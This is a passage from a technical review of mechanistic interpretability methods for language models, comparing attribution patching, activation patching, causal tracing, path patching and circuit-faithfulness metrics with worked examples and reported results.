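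The early effects look odd too. Skywork's rewards for the two responses in a helpfulness pair differ by 6.4 units on average, so a patch that merely made the preferred response resemble the other one should lower the reward by about that much. A drop of 30 suggests that the patch garbled the input, since the two responses have different words at the same positions.

Nadaf also used samples of very different sizes. He computed attributions for 200 pairs in each main category, and the last MLP block was in the top ten for at least 192 of the 200 in every category. He acknowledges that he patched only one pair per category, so −0.256 is an average over three pairs. Three pairs are too few to establish that direct attribution and patching tend to disagree in reward models. Even so, direct attribution is unsuitable for shortlisting components by total effect, because it leaves out an early block's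 effects through later blocks.

### Attribution patching against activation patching

Attribution patching should do better, since it estimates the effect of the patch itself, and sometimes it does very well. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) studied two models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They altered the instruction, for instance by swapping "left" and "right" or deleting it, and then restored the original activations at the attention output of one layer at a time. For the model GR00T N1.7, the Pearson correlation (which measures how close the points lie to a straight line) between the attribution estimates and the patching effects was 0.946, and the Spearman correlation was 0.972.

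For the second model, π0.5, the same comparison gave correlations of 0.089 and 0.097, neither distinguishable from zero. The worst cases involved directional words. In four layers, attribution patching predicted effects between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while activation patching found effects with the opposite sign that were at least dozens of times larger. Leaving out the directional changes raised the Spearman correlation only to 0.251 and barely changed the Pearson correlation, so these words only partly explain the disagreement. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that the linear estimate gets worse as more layers separate a component from the output. Depth alone can't explain the difference between the models, though, because GR00T's action module has 32 layers. Wulff and Cangelosi also ran activation patching on only a subset of layers, chosen partly from the attribution results, so they could have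 missed a layer that attribution patching wrongly scored as unimportant.

Zhang and Wang compared the two methods on language models, using three tasks. In indirect object identification (IOI), a model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". In the greater-than task, it completes the end year of a war, which has to be later than the start year. The factual task uses ordinary factual completions with the third token replaced by a random one. The table gives their results for attention heads. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs of heads that the two methods rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. "Top five found" is how many of the five heads with the largest patching effects were also in the top five by attribution patching. The error is the average error on those five heads, as a percentage of the range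 of true effects, before and after a correction explained below.

| Model and task | Kendall's τ | Top five found | Error | Error after five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 0.57 | 88% | 18.1% | 3.0% |
| GPT-2, greater-than | 0.69 | 70% | 44.1% | 23.3% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 0.35 | 82% | 22.3% | 18.0% |
| Pythia-410M, greater-than | 0.58 | 74% | 35.7% | 21.5% |
| Pythia-410M, factual | – | 31% | 68.7% | 64.4% |
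| Gemma-2-2B, IOI | 0.65 | 87% | 16.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 0.72 | 47% | 51.7% | 40.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 0.41 | 78% | 19.8% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | – | 46% | 53.2% | 48.7% |

Gemma-2-2B on factual prompts has the highest τ in the table. Attribution patching ordered about 86% of its pairs of heads correctly but found fewer than half of the top five. One reason is that τ counts every pair among 208 heads, most of which barely matter. Another is that Zhang and Wang averaged the scores over prompts before calculating τ, but seem to have counted the top five separately for each prompt. A high rank correlation over all components is therefore weak evidence that a short list contains the right ones. These results suggest that, for a prompt like the one about the Space Needle, a list of five heads would usually miss more than half of the true top five.

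The error also depends on the kind of component. Over all attention heads, the median error was between 4% and 7%, depending on the model. For MLP neurons, it was 33–35% if the patch came before the neuron's nonlinear function, but only 4–6% if it came after. A patch after the function already includes the function's effect, so the linear approximation has less to estimate. The median error was 42–45% for the whole residual stream, and 46% for whole MLP outputs in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

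### Flagging and correcting bad estimates

Zhang and Wang propose scoring every component with attribution patching, then flagging and correcting the unreliable scores. As an example of a bad estimate, suppose the output depends on one activation as $M(a) = a^3$, and a patch moves $a$ from 1 to 2, so that $\delta = 1$. The true effect is $8 - 1 = 7$. The slope at $a = 1$ is 3, so attribution patching predicts a change of 3.

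The slope itself is rising, and the second derivative at $a = 1$ is 6. The correction is half of this times $\delta^2$:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta = \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 6 \cdot 1^2 = 3$$

The reliability score $\tilde R$, the ratio of correction to estimate, is $3/3 = 1$, which is a clear warning that the estimate is unreliable. Adding the correction to the estimate gives 6 and cuts the error from 4 to 1. Splitting the patch into two steps of 0.5, and computing a new slope and second derivative at the start of each, gives 2.25 + 4.5 = 6.75. Doubling the number of steps therefore cuts the remaining error from 1 to 0.25, consistent with Zhang and Wang's bound, which shrinks with the square of the number of steps.

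In a real network $H$ is too large to store, but the correction only requires its product with $\delta$. One backward pass gives the gradient. The dot product of the gradient and $\delta$ is a single number, and a second backward pass through that number gives $H\delta$.

The procedure improved the estimate for head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2, which earlier research had identified as detecting repeated words. The head's true effect on the IOI task was 0.765, the seventh largest of 144 heads, but attribution patching estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th. Its $\tilde R$ was 1.32, far above the suggested threshold of 0.3. The one-step correction raised the estimate to 0.404, still only about half the true effect, and the rank to 12th. If a patch is too large, one step can increase the error. On Pythia-410M's IOI task, it raised the error from 22% to 47%, and the five-step version was needed to bring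 it down to 18%.

$\tilde R$ is a sensitive but imprecise warning of bad estimates. Zhang and Wang tested it on 3,600 estimates for heads and neurons in Pythia-410M. A threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the estimates and caught 89% of those that were wrong by more than half. Only 36% of the flagged estimates were that wrong, but the same figures imply that only about 3% of the unflagged ones were. The rate among unflagged estimates is what matters if someone is going to check the flagged components anyway.

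Patching is probably the best way to check flagged components. Computing $\tilde R$ to flag them already requires $\delta^\top H \delta$, which gives the one-step correction, so correcting only the flagged components saves no computation. Zhang and Wang report getting 97% of the benefit with 28% of the computation on GPT-2, but that figure appears to omit the computation needed for flagging. Refining the estimate for a single flagged component takes more backward passes, whereas one patched forward pass gives its exact effect on that prompt. The correction is useful mainly when one calculation covers all components together, but each component's term then also includes its interactions with the others.

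The correction helped least on factual prompts, where the five-step version left errors of 41–64% in the models in the table. Curvature may not be the main cause of these errors. Zhang and Wang also applied integrated gradients to one head at a time, which should converge on the exact patching effect as the number of steps grows. With ten steps, it still left an error of 41% on Gemma-2-2B's factual task. On Pythia-410M's IOI task, going from 10 steps to 35 raised the error from 17.3% to 18.5%. Some of the remaining error probably comes from a mismatch between how they computed the scores and how they ran the reference patches. They got better results when they replaced one landmark with another, such as the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum. On these prompts, the one-step correction removed 54% of the average error in GPT-2 and 59% in Pythia-410M.

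### Scores for learned features

Researchers increasingly score sparse autoencoder features instead of heads or neurons. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested such scores in GPT-2, using an autoencoder that splits the residual stream after layer 7 into 32,768 features. They trained probes on these features to distinguish positive from negative film reviews, and used SHAP, integrated gradients and a simple gradient method to score each feature's contribution to the probe. Then they raised 116 features one at a time at the last token, and measured how each intervention changed GPT-2's logit difference ("wonderful" minus "awful").

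The attribution methods agreed moderately to strongly with each other on the nonlinear probe, with rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. They agreed much less with the interventions. The size of a feature's SHAP score correlated with the size of its effect at 0.256 for the linear probe and 0.279 for the nonlinear one. For the direction of the effect, the SHAP correlations were −0.054 and −0.157, neither statistically significant. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement among attribution methods is no substitute for an intervention, which is sound advice regardless of how one judges the rest of the experiment.

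The failure on direction has a simpler cause than any weakness of SHAP. For the linear probe, the average score of feature $j$ over the reviews is

$$\Phi_j = w_j\,(\bar x_j - \mu_j)$$

where $w_j$ is the probe's weight, $\bar x_j$ the feature's mean activation on the reviews they scored and $\mu_j$ its mean on a background set of 100 other reviews. Both sets are random samples of the same dataset, so the difference in brackets should be close to zero, and its sign is largely a matter of chance. Multiplying by it scrambles the sign of the weight. The plain weights, with no attribution method at all, predicted direction with a correlation of 0.410.

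Another difficulty is that the scores explain the probe's output, while the interventions measure changes in GPT-2's. A feature can help a classifier recognise a positive review without making GPT-2 more likely to output "wonderful". Zhang and Wang tested about 2,500 autoencoder features in each of two GPT-2 layers, with scores and patches that measured effects on the same output. The correlation between attribution patching and activation patching was above 0.999. Each feature is only a small part of the residual stream, so the effect of changing it is approximately linear. A few features with much larger effects than the rest can inflate a Pearson correlation, and Zhang and Wang used a different task (IOI). Still, the contrast suggests that most of the disagreement in Xie and Al-Moubayed's experiment arose because the scores and interventions measured effects on different outputs.

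Agreement on size rose when they restricted the intervention to the last token, where they had computed the scores. The choice of candidate features mattered even more. For the linear probe, the mean correlation between each review's own SHAP scores and the effects of removing features from that review was 0.414. But many of the candidate features were inactive in the review, and removing an inactive feature changes nothing. Among active features only, the correlation fell to 0.202. For scores averaged over all reviews, the same restriction raised the correlation from −0.269 to 0.285. Including components that cannot have an effect can therefore make a score look better or worse than it is.

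They also edited sentences so that they knew where a change in sentiment came from. When they added a positive or negative clause, SHAP distinguished the features whose activation had changed from the others fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.792 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). When they deleted the one emotional word in a sentence, its AUROC was 0.520. GPT-2's logit difference moved in the expected direction in 77% of the deletions, so the change had reached the output, but the attribution scores did not locate it.

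### Choosing whole sets of components

So far each intervention has changed one component. Many researchers want a circuit, a small part of the network that produces the behaviour on its own, and for this they have to select components or the connections between them as a set. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for this purpose, *MIB*. A method ranks the connections, the evaluator keeps the top fraction $k$ at their normal values and replaces the rest with values from a different prompt, and the score compares the remaining circuit $C_k$ with the full network $N$:

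$$f(k) = \frac{M(C_k) - M(\varnothing)}{M(N) - M(\varnothing)}$$

Here $M(\varnothing)$ is the output measure with every connection replaced. The benchmark reports two summaries over a range of circuit sizes. CPR is the area under $f$ (higher is better), and CMD is the area between $f$ and 1 (lower is better). Mueller and colleagues found that gradient-based attribution methods and methods that learn which connections to keep did best at locating circuits.

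Zhang and Wang ran the benchmark on six combinations of model and task. On GPT-2's IOI task, plain attribution patching of connections had a CPR of 1.19 and a CMD of 0.035. EAP-IG, which averages gradients between the two prompts, scored 1.83 and 0.032, and the five-step correction scored 2.24 and 0.025. The correction did better than both older methods on both measures in five of the six cases. A CPR above 1 means that the circuits often outperformed the full network, which happens if the method leaves out connections that work against the right answer, so CMD better measures whether a circuit behaves like the model.

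For Gemma-2-2B on the IOI task, the two measures gave different rankings. EAP-IG had by far the highest CPR, 3.29, but plain attribution patching had the lowest CMD, 0.045, against 0.054 for both EAP-IG and the five-step correction. So the simplest estimate can produce the circuit that best matches the model. This is possible because the benchmark replaces many connections at once, and accurate estimates of their separate effects do not determine their combined effect.

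In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) found a looser agreement when they looked for the parts of Qwen3-4B that determine its choice between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. EAP-IG scores on short questions with two options peaked at layer 24, with a second peak in layers 31–35. Activation patching on 71 pairs of longer investment prompts, filtered from a set of 4,588 prompts, ranked the attention block of layer 24 first and the MLP blocks of layers 35 and 31 next. Because the two methods used different prompts, their agreement on layer 24 is unlikely to come from a quirk of one prompt format.

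The broader claim that four methods converge on layers 17–35 is less impressive, because that range covers 19 of the model's 36 layers. When Rios-Sialer and colleagues instead asked the model to classify goals as short-term or long-term, patching also found a group of MLP blocks in layers 8–11, well outside the range. Probe accuracy for the preference peaked at 99.2% at layer 26, but adding a steering vector changed the model's choices most at layers 19–22.

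### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows how a model produces one answer. Its nodes are features, and its connections are the features' contributions to each other. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) describe the method in *Circuit Tracing*. They first train a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder. Each of the transcoder's features reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to reproduce the outputs of the MLP blocks in that layer and later ones. They then replace the MLP blocks with these features to create a replacement model.

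The replacement is imperfect, so for each prompt they add an error term at every layer and position, equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the reconstruction. They also hold the attention weights and normalisation scales at their values from the original run. On that prompt, the replacement then gives exactly the original output, and the input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, error terms and token embeddings. The contribution of feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

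$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ the total weight of the paths between them. This is direct attribution again, with another feature as the target instead of a logit. The researchers then remove the nodes and connections that contribute little to the answer.

The contributions are exact for the replacement model, but the original model may work differently. Their exact match on the prompt isn't evidence that they work the same way, because the error terms guarantee that match however poor the features are. The researchers therefore suppress or strengthen a group of features in the original model and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. In a companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the graph ran from Dallas through features for Texas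 to "Austin". Replacing the Texas features with features for California made the model answer "Sacramento".

That is good evidence that the model used an intermediate step about the state. In general, though, the agreement is qualitative and uneven. Perturbations usually moved the output in the predicted direction, but the replacement model matched the original less closely over successive layers as errors accumulated. Without the error terms, the best replacement for an 18-layer test model predicted the same next token as the original only about half the time. The graph also takes the attention weights as given, so it leaves out why a head attended to "Dallas". Most of the perturbations tested features that were already in the graph, so they reveal little about what the graph missed.

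### When a score can serve as a shortlist

With only a few dozen or a few hundred components, it is usually best to patch all of them and skip the scores. Attribution scores are worth using, despite their errors, when there are hundreds of thousands of neurons or features and patching each one is impractical.

The evidence supports using attribution patching to choose which components to patch, provided that the score and the later patch use the same prompts, output measure, token positions and replacement values. The scores are most reliable for small components such as single features, and least reliable for whole MLP outputs and the residual stream. The list of candidates should be long, since in GPT-2 the head that detects repeated words would have been missing from a list of the top 20 heads but included in the top 30. After patching the listed components, researchers should base any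 claim about which ones matter on the patching effects instead of the scores.

Patching the listed components reveals false alarms but never omissions, so the researcher also has to patch some components with low scores. A random sample gives a usable bound. If a fraction $p$ of the unlisted components have effects large enough to matter, the chance that a sample of $n$ contains none of them is about $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

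$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Suppose a researcher scores 1,000 components, lists the 30 with the highest scores and patches a random 60 of the other 970. If none of the 60 has a large effect, then with 95% confidence no more than about 5% of the 970 do. That could still be 48 components, which is more than the list contains. The researcher could conclude that most low-scoring components matter little on these prompts, but not that the list is complete. If any of the 60 has a large effect, the list is too short or the score is unsuitable.

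Random sampling is also a poor way to find a single important component. With a list of 20 heads in GPT-2, a sample of 60 from the remaining 124 would have had a 48% chance of including the head that detects repeated words. The head's $\tilde R$ of 1.32 would have identified it immediately. It makes sense to patch a random sample as well as the unlisted components with a high $\tilde R$, because $\tilde R$ does not catch every error.

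## Designing an intervention that can test the claim

Attribution scores can suggest which components to alter, but the researcher still has to decide how to alter them. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that any such experiment requires, including the size of the component, the value that replaces its output and the token positions affected. They compared seven well-known studies and found that no two made all six choices the same way. It helps to settle the choices in order, starting with the behaviour being studied, because later ones depend on earlier ones.

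### The behaviour and the prompts

*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) defines a behaviour as a set of inputs and outputs on a specific dataset. The prompts are therefore part of the claim, and a result about landmarks and cities may not hold for athletes and their sports. The model should also answer the prompts correctly, since otherwise there is no behaviour to break or restore. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) kept only the 652 facts that the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J completed correctly.

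Activation patching also needs a second prompt, and it can only detect components that respond to the difference between the two. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the Colosseum, and the same reasoning applies to the Space Needle. Replacing the Space Needle with the Eiffel Tower picks out components that process the landmark. Changing "city" to "country" picks out those that select which attribute to give. Translating the prompt into Italian picks out those that track the language, and may miss those that recall the fact. The two prompts should have the same number of tokens, so that each activation goes into the matching position.

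Even within one sentence, the choice of which words to change affects what activation patching finds. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, studied GPT-2 on the indirect object task ("When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"). When they altered the second "John", patching missed most of the three "name mover" heads, which copy the answer to the output. Almost every version of the method found all three when they altered the first two names instead.

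A balanced set of prompts can remove some irrelevant effects. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of asking which of two animals is bigger. A component that makes common words more likely will affect the answer, but if half the prompts ask which animal is smaller, its contribution cancels on average. In prompts about landmarks, each city should be the right answer as often as it is the wrong one.

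### The output measure

Probability is easy to understand but responds unevenly to changes inside the model. Adding 2 to the logit of "Seattle" multiplies its odds by about 7.4, which raises a probability of 0.1% to 0.7% but a probability of 20% to 65%. A component could make the same contribution in two runs and look important in only one.

Measuring probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. GPT-2 has two heads that do this on the indirect object task. Zhang and Nanda looked for them by restoring clean activations in a corrupted run, where the probability of the original answer averaged 0.03, so no patch could lower the average by more than 0.03. One of the two heads had an effect of −0.022, just short of the cut-off of −0.027, so the probability measure missed it. The logit difference detected both heads.

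Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most, but they warn that it can make a patch that damages the model look successful. Suppose the logit of "Seattle" minus the logit of "Paris" is 4 on the clean prompt and −4 on the corrupted one. A patch that damages the model enough to make the two logits equal will bring the difference to 0, which looks like a 50% recovery. The researcher can catch this by checking whether the logit of "Seattle" went up or only the logit of "Paris" went down.

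Accuracy is too coarse for a search, because a component can contribute a good deal without changing the top answer. It is more useful in a final test of whether the model still gets the answer right. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the whole output distribution has moved, so it suits claims about everything the model might output next, but it also registers changes unrelated to cities. Calculating a measure takes little compute compared with running the model, so it makes sense to record several and to name one in advance as the main result.

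### The size of the component

*Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), lists the usual candidates for intervention, from the whole residual stream through attention heads and MLP blocks to single neurons and sparse autoencoder features. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with the residual stream and moving to smaller parts. Patching the residual stream narrows down the relevant layers and positions in relatively few runs, but each patch replaces everything the stream contains at that point, so it cannot show which earlier component supplied the useful information.

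Some researchers patch several neighbouring layers together because single layers have little effect. This can make a behaviour look more concentrated than it is. On factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda compared patching a window of MLP layers at once with patching the same layers separately and adding up the effects. The peak effect from joint patching was 1.40 times the peak from the summed effects for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. The layers may do something together that none does alone, so the result applies to the whole window and doesn't justify singling out its middle layer. Zhang and Nanda recommend trying single layers first.

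### The replacement value

Ablation replaces a component's normal output, usually with zero, its average output over many prompts, or its output on another prompt. The last option, called resample ablation, can use either a random prompt or one that matches the original except for the fact in question.

The measured effect of a head depends on what replaces its output. Suppose a head at the last position adds 3 to the difference between "Seattle" and "Paris" on the Space Needle prompt, 2 on average over landmark prompts, and −1 on the Eiffel Tower prompt. Suppose also that nothing else in the network responds when the head's output changes. Replacing the output with zero lowers the difference by 3, which is everything the head adds. Replacing it with the average lowers the difference by 1, which is what the head adds beyond its usual contribution. Copying in the Eiffel Tower output lowers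 the difference by 4, which is the effect of having this landmark rather than that one. For a claim about a particular fact, the matched prompt is usually the best choice.

Miller and colleagues show that the choice of replacement value for an activation can determine which components belong to the correct circuit. They used a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, so its workings were already known. At each position, it outputs the fraction of characters so far that are x's. One attention head uses each token's position, which it receives directly from the input. Zeroing that connection removes the position information, but resampling preserves it because positions are the same in every prompt. The connection is therefore part of the circuit under zero ablation but not under resampling. Three automatic search methods that used resampling scored perfectly against the circuit defined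 by resampling. Earlier researchers had concluded that these methods failed to recover the full circuit because they had scored the results against the circuit defined by zeroing.

Zero has no special meaning for most components, and setting an activation to zero can push the model into a state that no prompt would produce. An average activation is closer to normal but may still match no real activation. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) gives this as a reason to use activations from other prompts. An average also depends on the prompts used to compute it. Miller and colleagues found that the score of one circuit kept rising as they averaged over more prompts.

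### Noising and denoising

Patching can go in either direction. In noising, the researcher runs the clean prompt and copies in a corrupted activation, to see whether the model no longer gives the correct answer. In denoising, the researcher runs the corrupted prompt and copies in a clean activation, to see whether the correct answer returns. Heimersheim and Nanda describe noising as testing whether a component is necessary to maintain the behaviour, and denoising as testing whether it is sufficient to restore it.

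The two tests can disagree completely. Suppose components A and B both feed into C, which produces the answer. Both A and B are on in the clean run and off in the corrupted run. In an AND arrangement, C works only if both are on. In an OR arrangement, either one is enough.

| Arrangement | Noising A (B stays on) | Denoising A (B stays off) |
|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | Answer lost, so A is detected | Answer still missing, so A is not detected |
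| C = A OR B | Answer survives, so A is not detected | Answer returns, so A is detected |

The same holds for B. Noising therefore finds A and B in the AND arrangement, denoising finds them in the OR arrangement, and both methods find C every time. A figure caption in the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) matches noising with OR and denoising with AND, but working through the four cases shows this is backwards.

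AND arrangements arise when components work in sequence. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". If the corrupted prompt is random words, noising either the head or the neuron breaks the answer. Denoising the head does nothing, because the word "Peace" is still missing. But denoising the neuron alone restores the answer, because its clean activation already includes the effects of the earlier components. OR arrangements arise when one component can back up another, which can also make an important head look unimportant.

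The choice of corrupted prompt affects which components each test can detect. If the corrupted prompt switches off only A in the AND arrangement, denoising A restores the answer because B is already on. Neither test detects B, because its activation is the same in both runs. Narrow changes to the prompt make denoising more sensitive and noising less sensitive, so Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow changes for exploring and a wider range of changes for confirming a finished hypothesis.

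### What "necessary" commits a researcher to

Joshi and colleagues use a stricter sense of "necessary". For them, to call a set of components $S$ necessary on a given input $x_0$ is to make a counterfactual claim, that without $S$ the output on that input would have been different:

$$y_{h_S \leftarrow 0}(x_0) \neq y(x_0)$$

A patching study normally reports only an average over prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda advise testing in both directions. Joshi and colleagues regard this as a practical step towards the stronger claim, but not as proof of it.

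An average effect does not show what happened on each prompt. If noising a block lowers the logit difference by an average of 1.0 over 200 prompts, the drop may be 1.0 on every prompt. It may also be 4.0 on 50 prompts and zero on the other 150, in which case the block was not necessary for most of the answers. Anyone who wants to explain why the model gave a particular answer needs the result for that prompt.

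Whether a component is necessary also depends on what stays fixed. In the OR arrangement, A is necessary only when B is off, because removing A changes nothing while B stays on. "A is necessary" therefore has no definite meaning until the researcher specifies the state of B. A noising result is best read as showing that the behaviour depended on the component for the replacement and prompts used, with the other components free to respond.

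### Causal tracing step by step

Meng and colleagues' causal tracing is a form of denoising. In the clean run, the model processes "The Space Needle is in the city of" and the researcher saves every activation. In the corrupted run, the model processes the same prompt, but with random noise added to the embeddings of the subject tokens, "The Space Needle". The noise has three times the standard deviation of the embeddings. The third run repeats the corrupted run, except that the researcher restores one clean activation, or the clean activations of several neighbouring layers, and lets the later layers continue from there.

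Hase and colleagues write the effect of restoring the activation $v_{(t,\ell)}$ at token $t$ and layer $\ell$ as

$$\text{effect} = p(o \mid s_{\text{noise}}, r, v_{(t,\ell)}) - p(o \mid s_{\text{noise}}, r)$$

where $o$ is the right answer, $s_{\text{noise}}$ the noised subject and $r$ the rest of the prompt. In their Space Needle example, the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run. They then restored windows of ten MLP layers at each token. To compare prompts, they divide the effect by the largest recovery possible:

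$$\text{fractional effect} = \frac{p(o \mid s_{\text{noise}}, r, v_{(t,\ell)}) - p(o \mid s_{\text{noise}}, r)}{p(o \mid s, r) - p(o \mid s_{\text{noise}}, r)}$$

For the Space Needle, the denominator is 0.923 − 0.001 = 0.922. If restoring some window raised the probability of "Seattle" to 0.470, the effect would be 0.469 and the fractional effect about 0.51. A value of 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. The fraction becomes unstable if the clean probability of the answer is low. With a clean probability of 0.02 and a corrupted one of 0.01, an increase of two percentage points counts as a recovery of 200%.

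Meng and colleagues averaged the unscaled effect over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at the last subject token recovered 8.7 points at layer 15. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, but restoring attention outputs there recovered only 1.6.

These results show that certain activations contain enough information about the subject for the rest of the model to recover much of the answer, but not that the same layer retrieved that information. Like the neuron in the "Nobel Peace" example, a restored activation contains the results of all the earlier computation on the clean input.

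Meng and colleagues also restored the clean residual stream at one layer while holding the later MLP blocks at that token to their corrupted outputs. Restoring the lowest layers then no longer helped, while restoring higher layers worked almost as well as before. Holding the attention blocks fixed did not have a similar effect. This is better evidence that the middle MLP blocks do some necessary processing, because it tests what happens between the restored layer and the output. But it is still evidence about activations, and tracing is a poor guide to which layer's weights to edit.

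### How much the method changes the result

Zhang and Nanda repeated causal tracing on GPT-2 XL, corrupting the subject either by adding noise or by replacing it with a similar one, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower. Restoring MLP layers at the last subject token produced a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak hardly stood out with replacement. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise.

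The output measure also affected which tokens seemed to matter. For each combination of methods, Zhang and Nanda summed the effects over all layers at the last subject token and divided that sum by the total for the middle subject tokens.

| How they corrupted the subject | Ratio using probability | Ratio using logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement with a similar subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Random noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

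Three of the four combinations point to the last subject token, one of them only slightly, and the fourth points to the middle tokens. So the special role of the last subject token depends partly on measuring probability. Meng and colleagues reported that their results were robust to different noise settings, but that check did not combine these two changes.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the mechanism itself, as well as removing information about the subject. On the indirect object task, the name mover heads normally give 0.58 of their attention to the right name. After noise, they give 0.26 to the right name and 0.21 to the wrong one. Replacement only swapped the roles of the two names and left the heads working normally. Restoring the heads that guide the name movers brought the logit difference back to 1.04 after replacement, but only to 0.49 after noise. On some arithmetic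 tasks in GPT-J, replacement also gave the sharper peaks. Zhang and Nanda do not dismiss results obtained with noise, but replacement is the safer choice when a suitable prompt exists.

The same sensitivity affects tests of whole circuits. *Interpretability in the Wild*, the 2022 paper that described GPT-2's circuit for the indirect object task, tested the circuit by replacing everything outside it with average activations. The circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. When Miller and colleagues changed the type of replacement, the token positions, or whether they altered whole components or the connections between them, some combinations gave scores above 100% or below 0%. The version closest to the original hypothesis, with specific connections at specific positions, had a median score well over 100%.

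A circuit's recovery percentage depends on whether one averages across prompts before or after dividing. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1. Averaging the logit differences first gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Calculating the percentage for each prompt gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Miller and colleagues found the same pattern in the real GPT-2 circuit, where some individual prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of per cent. Small denominators inflate the percentages in any model. A paper that reports only "the circuit recovers 87%" omits information that readers need to interpret the figure, including how much it varies between prompts.

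### Testing a more detailed hypothesis

Activation patching shows that a component matters, but not which later components use its output. Path patching tests a particular route. In the version that *Interpretability in the Wild* introduced, the researcher gives one head its corrupted output, freezes the other heads at their clean values and records what the chosen receiver would then compute. A final clean run inserts only that recorded value into the receiver and measures the logit difference. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended the idea to any set of routes. A network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its output to its input, can be written with a separate copy of the input for every route:

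$$G(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = f_1(f_0(x_3) + x_2) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

The researcher feeds the original prompt through the routes that are important under the hypothesis, and a different prompt through the rest. If the hypothesis is right, the output should hardly change. One study applied this test to induction, a model's habit of continuing a repeated phrase as it did the first time, in a small two-layer transformer. The standard explanation, in which one head marks what came before each token and a second head uses that mark, accounted for only 28.2% of the effect. Adding some routes through other heads raised this to 48.6%. The explanation therefore included real components but left out much of what they did.

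An interchange intervention is activation patching from another prompt, used to test a stated algorithm. Suppose the hypothesis is that a certain activation represents the landmark, and that later layers combine it with the relation to find the answer. Copying in the activation from an Eiffel Tower prompt should then produce "Paris" after "in the city of" and "France" after "in the country of". The researcher counts how often the model gives the predicted answer. This test is much more demanding than checking that the answer changed, since a damaged model would rarely produce the right new answer in both cases. Geiger (2025) treats this approach, called causal abstraction, as a common framework for most intervention methods, including path patching and causal tracing. Its main difficulty, as Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* acknowledges, is that the researcher has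 to guess which activation corresponds to which step of the algorithm, and a wrong guess can miss real structure.

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* tests a hypothesis about how a network works by swapping activations that the hypothesis implies are interchangeable. For example, if a block passes on only the city, its output for the Space Needle should be interchangeable with its output for any other landmark in Seattle. The researcher makes every swap the hypothesis permits, and replaces activations that should be irrelevant with activations from random prompts. If performance falls, the hypothesis has left something out. If performance holds up, the hypothesis has passed a severe test, although errors in opposite directions can still cancel in an average. The method is hard to apply to large models because the number of routes from input to output grows exponentially with the number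 of layers. Redwood Research tried it on a small language model and on a model trained to check whether brackets balance.

### Controls

Removing almost any part of a network has some effect, so a result needs something to compare it with. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, provide a recent example with most of the controls one would want. They gave Pythia-410M long strings of the symbols B and C, and measured how its preference between two answer words changed when the number of B's rose from 50 to 150. Write $\Delta$ for that change. They searched for small sets of heads behind it, using one score for removing the heads' outputs and another for patching in averages from prompts with the other count:

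$$\text{removal} = 1 - \frac{|\Delta_{\text{ablated}}|}{|\Delta|}, \qquad \text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{|\Delta - \Gamma|}{|\Delta|}$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{ablated}}$ is the change that remains after ablation, and $\Gamma$ is the shift that patching produces. If $\Delta$ is 2 and ablation leaves 0.5, removal is 0.75. If patching shifts the preference by 1.6, recovery is 0.8, but if it overshoots to 3, recovery is only 0.5. They patched in both directions, from high counts to low and from low to high, because an average over both can hide a failure in one.

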